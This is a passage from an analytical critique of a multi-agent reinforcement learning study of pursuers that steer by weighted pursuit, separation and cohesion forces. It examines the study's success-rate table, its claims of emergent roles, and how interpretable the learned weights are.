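Suppose the nearest evader is three cells to the right of a pursuer and four up, and the only teammate in range is one cell to the pursuer's left. The pursuit force is (0.6, 0.8), the separation force is (1, 0), and the cohesion force is zero because the teammate is too close. With weights of 0.7 for pursuit, 0.2 for separation and 0.1 for cohesion, the total is (0.62, 0.56), so the pursuer moves right. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is (0.58, 0.64), so it moves up.

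Lehis and colleagues compared these pursuers with three that had ordinary networks and were trained with DDPG (the single-agent method that MADDPG extends), PPO (which adjusts a policy in small steps) and DQN (a deep Q-network). They trained each method ten times with different seeds, for 1,000 games of up to 100 steps. The first four rows show how often the pursuers caught both evaders.

| | Three forces | Standard DDPG | PPO | DQN |
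|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 85.2% | 72.6% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| 15 pursuers | 81.7% | 67.1% | 61.8% | 54.3% |
| Faster evaders | 75.3% | 60.4% | 52.0% | 45.6% |
| Moving obstacles | 69.8% | 57.3% | 49.2% | 40.1% |
| Average steps to capture, training conditions | 28.9 | 39.7 | 44.2 | 48.5 |

The three-force pursuers did best in every condition. The evidence is slight for Lehis and colleagues' conclusion that these pursuers also generalise better. The pursuers' lead over standard DDPG was 12.6 percentage points in the training conditions and between 12.5 and 14.9 points in the others, so their performance fell almost as much as DDPG's when conditions changed.

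It is also unclear how much the learned weights contributed. The force formulas already steer a pursuer toward an evader, while the other methods had to learn to do this in only 1,000 games. Testing the same three forces with fixed weights would show whether learning the weights helps.

### Do the weights reveal roles?

Lehis and colleagues report that the pursuers took on different roles without instruction. They describe one as a pursuit specialist (average α of about 0.94), another as favouring cohesion (β about 0.97), and a third as favouring separation (γ about 0.96). They call five others generalists, with all three weights between about 0.95 and 0.98.

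The generalists' figures can't be the weights in the formula, because those weights add up to 1. The researchers may have plotted the network's outputs before the softmax, or rescaled the weights, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, these figures are poor evidence of roles.

Even correct weights would not show which force moves a pursuer most, because the forces differ in length. The pursuit force has a length of 1, while the separation force often reached 3 or 4 for some pursuers. With a pursuit weight α of 0.6 and a separation weight γ of 0.2, the pursuit force contributes 0.6 and a separation force of length 3.5 contributes 0.7. A reader looking only at the weights would conclude that the pursuer mainly chases, although avoiding its neighbours contributes more to its movement. Multiplying each weight by the length of its force would give a better measure.

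The paper also reports that the pursuers encircled evaders and illustrates this with one game, but it doesn't count how often this happened. In the experiments, a pursuer captured an evader by coming within one cell of it, so the pursuers didn't need to encircle an evader to capture it. As with the simulated wolves, encirclement would not show that the pursuers had a plan.

### Readable parts and an opaque network

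A more general objection is that naming the forces leaves their weights unexplained. A network with two layers of 128 units still sets the weights, and a researcher who sees γ rise doesn't know which part of the observation caused it. Readable code can have a similar limitation. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), the language model GPT-4o wrote programs for pursuers and evaders in a game of car tag. One pursuer program searches through simulated continuations of the game before each move, so someone who has read all of its code may still have to run it to know where the pursuer will go.

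Three weights are much easier to inspect and alter than hundreds of activations. If a researcher sets one of the weights, γ, to zero, the formula gives the new movement exactly, whereas a change to a hidden layer passes through further layers of the network before it affects the action.

The formula also limits what the network can do. When a pursuer has no teammates in range and the evader is outside the separation radius, only the pursuit force remains. The pursuer then follows pure pursuit, as closely as the grid allows, whatever the network's weights are. Training therefore cannot make it aim ahead of the evader, which an ordinary network might learn to do.

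A researcher could test how much the opaque part matters by fixing each pursuer's weights at their averages and replaying the games, including games against faster evaders. If the team still caught the evaders as often, the formula with three constants would completely describe pursuers that play equally well. If the team did much worse, the changes in the weights would matter, and the researcher could train a small tree to predict the weights from the observation. The tree would need to be tested for fidelity like any other copy.
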